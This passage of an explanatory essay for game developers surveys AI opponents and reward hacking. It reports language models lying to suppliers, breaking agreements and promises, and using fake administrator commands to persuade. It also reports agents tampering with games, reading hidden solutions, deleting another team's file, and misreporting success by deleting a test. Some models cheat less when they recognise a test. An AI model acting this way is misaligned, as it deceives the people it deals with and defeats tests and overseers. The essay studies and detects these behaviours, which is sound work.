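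The models could also deceive suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. When the supplier refused, the model told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. A computer rival in a strategy game would have the same weakness if it believed a player's false claim that someone else had offered 200 gold for a town.

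### What is a promise worth?

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models operate vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to agree on a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Nothing enforced the agreement, and GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 had kept to the agreed price, and its water sales fell to zero overnight.

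In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) measured how often models keep their promises in the board game *Diplomacy*, where players negotiate and then give orders to their armies simultaneously. Four models broke 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral, but 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player's units.

A computer rival that pays the same for every promise will therefore overpay for promises of support. If a promise is worth 100 gold when kept and nothing when broken, then at these rates a promise of neutrality is worth 70 to 90 gold on average, and a promise of support only 24 to 34.

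The figures are rough because they come from eight games per model, and another language model decided which promises the players had made and broken. That model also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, since between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders in the main benchmark were invalid. Duffy and colleagues also didn't measure how much a model gained by breaking promises.

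Their separate test of persuasion does involve exploitation. One model played a country that all the others considered an enemy, and had to improve those relationships using a particular method. Fake administrator commands succeeded 31 percent of the time and lies 11 percent, while appeals to reason achieved very little. Mistral-Small, a small model, controlled all the other countries, so stronger models may be harder to fool.

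### A test for assets that return

None of these studies lets a model buy an asset that can go back to the seller. Trades in *SidConArena* are final, and the games with the profit-seeking opponent end after one deal. Vending-Bench has refunds, but it doesn't test whether a model would buy the same thing repeatedly.

A developer could test this with a single gold mine and a few rules:

1. The mine pays its owner 10 gold at the start of each turn.
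2. After each payment, there is a 5 percent chance that the game ends.
3. If the game continues, the mine returns to the seller with probability *p*, and the buyer gets no refund.
4. The seller can immediately offer the mine again.

The prompt states all of these rules, including the value of *p*, and tells the model to finish with as much gold as possible on average. The model also needs a treasury large enough to last the whole test.

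The chance that the game ends has the same effect as the earlier discount of *g* = 0.95, so the correct price at every sale is the value of a returning asset with a yield of 10. The last column shows the cost of ignoring returns and always paying 200, the price of a mine that the buyer could keep.

| Chance of return | Correct price | Average number of sales | Average loss when always paying 200 |
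|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 103 | 1.95 | 190 |
| 10% | 69 | 2.9 | 380 |
| 20% | 42 | 4.8 | 760 |

For example, at a 20 percent chance of return, the buyer pays an average of 960 gold (4.8 × 200) for an income of 200.

The developer should first offer the mine at prices from 10 to 250 gold, using a new conversation for each offer and repeating each price often enough to average out random variation. The model should accept prices below the correct one and refuse those above it. If the highest price it accepts hardly falls as *p* rises, it is not accounting for the chance of return. The low prices are needed to detect a model that avoids overpaying only by refusing every offer.

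Next, the developer should let the mine return and be sold again within the same conversation. The rules give the exact chance of return, so the buyer learns nothing new from losing the mine once. A model that paid the correct price the first time should pay it again. If it paid too much at first, a lower second offer may be an improvement, so the developer should compare every price with the benchmark, not the previous sale.

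The developer can then test how wording affects what the model pays. They could call the mine a town, a relic or a Ship, write "one in five" instead of "20 percent", or let the seller claim that the mine hardly ever comes back. None of this changes the correct price, so any consistent change in what the model pays must come from the wording.

Another useful test is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to calculate what the mine is worth. The best current models can probably do this. If a model gets the sum right but still overpays when someone offers it the mine, a procedure like the one in Anthropic's shop could help by making it calculate the value before replying. If it gets the sum wrong, the game's code should calculate the price instead.

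A harder version would use a seller whose prompt comes from the search that Wang, Politi and colleagues used, and would report the buyer's average loss. Another would remove the random returns and let the seller take the mine back for 15 gold after any payment. A seller who wants to make money will do this at the first opportunity, because the mine is worth 200 gold to someone who can keep it. The buyer should therefore expect a single payment and offer no more than 10 gold. The prompt no longer states the chance of a return, so the buyer has to work this out from the seller's incentives.

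## Checking whether a learning agent exploits its own score

Instead of prompting a language model to trade, a developer could train an opponent and reward it with one point for every town it acquires. The opponent might then learn to repeatedly give up a town and take it back, much as human players do with computer rivals. Its score would rise even though it was trading badly.

Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which announced a public list of cases, limits the term "specification gaming" to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The best-known cases in games and simulators involve rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly by going in circles, errors in the simulator, or interference with the opponent or the scoring.

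### Rewards that pay on every lap

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. People usually try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

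The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. A benchmark based only on scores would have ranked it above people who finished the race.

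How much such a loop is worth depends on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose a lap of the lagoon takes ten turns and earns 1 point at the end, while finishing the race takes ten turns and earns 5 points once. If g is again the amount by which the agent multiplies a reward for each turn of delay, the two plans have these values:

| g | Circling forever | Finishing the race |
|---|---|---|
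| 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

A developer who makes an agent more patient, perhaps so that it plans further ahead, can make a previously harmless loop worth exploiting.

The simplest repair would be to let each target give points only once, much as Firaxis capped the favour for reviving a rival in *Civilization VI*. OpenAI suggested more generally that an agent could imitate people, who nearly always try to finish, or that a person could occasionally rate its play. The agent could also train on many racing games and infer that finishing matters in all of them, though it might infer the wrong thing about a new game. Imitation only works for things that people can demonstrate, as Rudner and Toner point out, which is a drawback for anyone building a strong opponent.

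The *CoastRunners* score came with the game, but developers can also create a loop for an agent to exploit when they try to help it learn. When an agent would rarely reach the goal by chance, as in *NetHack*, developers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent got a reward for moving closer and no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

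### A loop that may not be a hack

Language models can fall into loops without any training on the game. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on text versions of small games that researchers had built to study safety. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent sees, and a hidden score that measures what the designer wants.

In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a small track and rewards it for stepping onto arrow tiles along the way. In one recorded game, GPT-5-mini began moving on and off a single arrow tile after step 36, and continued even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

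| Model | Average observed reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behaviour reward hacking, but completing laps earned more than twice as much observed reward, so by Krakovna's standard the loop looks more like a poor solution. The prompt also didn't explain the goal or the rewards. When the researchers told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

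Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are better evidence of reward hacking. They trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, which went up while the hidden score stayed the same or fell. They think the models already played well enough to find a strategy that earned reward, and settled on it before trying anything better. Larger models (up to 14 billion parameters) and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem.

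### Shaping rewards that cancel out

A developer can add rewards for progress without creating a loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that don't come from a "potential", a number Φ(s) that the developer assigns to every state s of the game. A natural potential for the bicycle is minus its distance from the goal, which rises as the bicycle gets closer. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

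F = gΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the bicycle circles through three points, A, B and C, which are 10, 8 and 5 metres from the goal. The naive reward gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts nothing for metres lost. The shaped reward uses the formula with g = 1.

| Move | Change in distance | Naive reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 to 8 | 2 | −8 + 10 = 2 |
| B to C | 8 to 5 | 3 | −5 + 8 = 3 |
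| C to A | 5 to 10 | 0 | −10 + 5 = −5 |
| Whole lap | | 5 | 0 |

The naive reward gives 5 points on every lap, so the agent can score more by circling than by reaching the goal. The shaped reward adds up to zero over a lap, whatever the distances are, because it adds each position's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure.

With g below 1, this is harder to see. At g = 0.95, the three moves earn 2.4, 3.25 and −4.5, a total of 1.15. Standing still at A would earn the bicycle 0.5 per turn. Discounted to the start, three turns are worth about 1.43 either way. Circling forever and riding straight to the goal, where the potential is 0, also earn the same discounted extra reward, exactly 10. A tester who checks shaped rewards for loops should therefore compare a lap with another way of spending the same turns, not with zero.

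Because these rewards add the same amount to every plan, they don't change which plan is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make the wrong plan best in some games. For the opponent that collects towns, a suitable potential is the number of towns it owns, so it would gain a point for taking a town and lose a point for giving one up.

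The guarantee covers only the added rewards, so shaping would not have helped the *CoastRunners* agent. The targets were part of the game's own score and would still have been worth the same points. The guarantee also concerns the best possible plan, which an agent may not find in training. A badly chosen potential can still slow its learning.

A potential works much like a rival's fixed values in a trading cycle. If a rival trades each good at a fixed value, the logarithms of the exchange rates in a cycle add up to zero, as the shaped rewards do.

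The comparison between prices and potentials fails when the values are wrong. A rival with wrong prices loses gold even without a trading cycle, but wrong potentials leave the best plan unchanged because the errors cancel out. A profitable trading cycle must also end when the rival runs out of gold, whereas an agent can collect points from a reward loop for as long as the game lasts, because nobody has to supply them.

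### Errors in the simulator

An agent can also score well by exploiting an error in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who used evolutionary algorithms to design programs and simulated creatures. These algorithms score many candidates, keep the best, and fill the next generation with slightly altered copies of them.

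In 1997, Robert Feldt used this method to develop software that stops planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Good software stops the plane quickly without putting much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected good programs to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

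Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some numbers in its calculation of force were too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. A program could therefore brake with enormous force, which would have been disastrous in reality, and still get a recorded force of zero and a perfect score.

A simulator's behaviour can be an error for one purpose and not for another. In 2019, OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders got 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite score.

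*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes six stages of play in a game of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. After the hiders began making the ramps unusable, the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019) explains that an agent could move a box it was holding even when its feet were off the ground.

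The researchers hadn't expected this "box surfing", according to Quanta Magazine, and nobody could do it with a real box. Still, the seekers did find the hiders, which was their goal. Box surfing would have been a serious problem if OpenAI had wanted to train robots for the real world, but it was an interesting result in a study of how agents learn to use tools.

The hiders eventually stopped the surfing by locking every box before they built a shelter. An opponent that loses points to a loophole like this has a reason to close it, but nobody in the aircraft simulation had a reason to interfere.

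### Interfering with the opponent or the score

An agent can also win by stopping its opponent from playing. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinitely large board, where the first player to get five in a row won. One entry, which used an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far from the rest of the game. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

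The network had no information about its opponents' memory, and evolution kept networks that won. Language models can read files and instructions, so they can interfere with a game using more information about what their actions will do. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models trained to reason step by step, when told to beat a strong chess engine, tampered with the game instead of winning by legal moves.

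A more systematic test, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 models access to a small file system while they played text games. The researchers planted ways to cheat in the file system, and a program recorded when a model used one. Each model played 21 games, with five runs per game and three rounds per run. A run counted as hacked if the model cheated in any round.

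| Planted hack | Average share of runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| Exploiting a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Changing what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

The last row is closest to the tic-tac-toe case. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of that average, since no other model interfered with its opponent in more than 6 percent of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also exploited bugs least often, so a low rate of one kind of cheating is little evidence of how often a model cheats in other ways.

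Roth and colleagues also varied the conditions for five of the models. Most of them cheated more as the games became harder, for example when a word puzzle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less. When models could remember earlier rounds, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

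Automatic detection avoids arguments about whether a model meant to cheat. However, the program counted any look at the hidden solution as a hack, even if the model was only exploring the files, and it could not detect a hack that nobody had planted.

### How often current models cheat

Most recent tests of reward hacking use office, coding or research tasks instead of games. They are still relevant to a game developer who wants to use a language model as an opponent or tester, but the measured rates of reward hacking vary enormously because the tests are designed differently.

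*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models multi-step tasks with shortcuts that might arise naturally, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that grades the work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a known shortcut in each of its small machine-learning tasks. The most current figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

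| Test | Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13 | 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| *BAITBENCH* | 7 | 57.1% across all models |
| Gray Swan | 20 | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen |

*BAITBENCH* presents its rate as a lower bound on how often agents will take a shortcut when one is available. But shortcuts planted in small artificial tasks may be easier to find than those in ordinary work, so the rate could be too high. Asking the agents to submit only valid results lowered the rate by just 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid.

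Rankings can change between tests too. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test, though the margin of error for Opus 5.5 was wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent). On a different set of tasks, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5.

peralice also tried adding one sentence to the prompt of a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, an earlier model, it only fell from 57 to 53 percent. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that a low rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

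Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report published with the model. According to the card, in 43 percent of audit records the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped one of its choices. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the awareness changed the models' behaviour. If a model behaved better when it suspected a test, the audit would be too optimistic, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether this happened.

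Records of real work avoid some of this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found serious misreporting of success in about 2 percent. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

### Looking for loops before training

The easiest check is to list, before training, every reward that an agent can collect more than once, then look for a way to repeat it without making progress. In *CoastRunners*, the reappearing targets would have been on that list. In a small game, the developer can automate the search with the method used to find trading cycles, with states as nodes and rewards as edge weights.

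A repeatable reward can be intentional, such as a gold mine that pays its owner every turn. The developer therefore has to compare the best loop with the best plan that plays the game as intended, using the discount factor the agent will use in training. For shaped rewards, it is easier to check that each one is a difference in potential.

This check can't find the aircraft exploit or the tic-tac-toe exploit, because neither involved a loop. It will also miss any loop that passes through states the developer left out of the model. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, a tool for auditing AI benchmarks for exploitable flaws. An automated audit can also miss flaws.

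### Comparing the score with a separate measure

After training an agent, the developer compares its score with a measure closer to the real goal, such as races finished, levels descended or games won against a fixed set of opponents. If the score rises but the other measure doesn't improve, that is a strong sign that the agent is exploiting the score. In hide-and-seek, the developer needs a separate measure even to detect progress, because one team's gain is always the other's loss. OpenAI suggested testing the agents on other tasks that require the same skills.

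The separate measure must stay out of training, or it becomes another target. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the maximum height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which fell over and swung their feet into the air.

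The second measure should also come from different code. In Feldt's simulation, a second measure of stress on the pilot would have given an excellent result, because it would have used the same faulty force. Even when the measure is sound, an agent can score well for the wrong reason. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's games, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

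Hidden tests may help detect cheating less than developers hope. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. Tests that the agents couldn't see improved detection only minimally over a language model that judged their work.

### Watching recorded play

Watching a few games can immediately reveal exploits that the scores don't show. Krcah's second scoring rule produced creatures that scored almost ten times better, but he discovered that they weren't jumping only when he watched them. During the development of *NERO*, a video game in which players train robots, robots that were supposed to learn to walk round walls instead learned to wiggle straight up them, because of a bug in the game's engine.

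The developer should watch the highest-scoring games and those from just before and after a sudden jump in the score. A random sample is useful too, because an exploit that adds a little to the score in every game won't stand out among the best results. For the trading opponent, a list of who owned each town on each turn would be easier to check than hours of play.

A recording shows only what the simulator displays, so Feldt's planes would have appeared to stop smoothly. With language models, the record can also mislead because the model wrote part of it. When an automatic grader flagged cheating by Fable 5.2, peralice at first thought some of the flags were mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code.

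Researchers often use another language model as a judge because there are too many records for people to read. Gabor and colleagues found their judge highly effective in clear cases, while Roth and colleagues warn that such judges can be unreliable. Both could be right, since clear cases are easier to judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants hacks in coding tasks, partly to avoid relying on judges. The tested model's written reasoning often helps identify cheating. In 72 percent of the cheating that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found, the model explained why it was taking the shortcut.

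### Retesting after each change

Closing one loophole often exposes another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model did not rule out. After they patched the model, the algorithm found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

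After a repair, the developer should train several new agents and repeat all the earlier checks. As with the attacks on KataGo, replaying the old agent isn't enough. Even the new agents may miss an exploit.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment removed 87.7 percent of the cheating without making models less successful at the tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The developer should therefore test the agent in some games it is likely to lose, since that is when a shortcut is most useful to it.

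Language models also need to start each retest with no memory of earlier exploits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94 percent cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as failed. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70 percent of agents that had previously seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. A developer who leaves records of an old exploit in an agent's memory could see the agent copy it and wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

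The test may also need repair. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, he measured how fast the organism reproduced in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms got faster anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them.

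Ofria made the test inputs match those in the main environment. Organisms then evolved that sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so many passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each family line reproduced in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors there.
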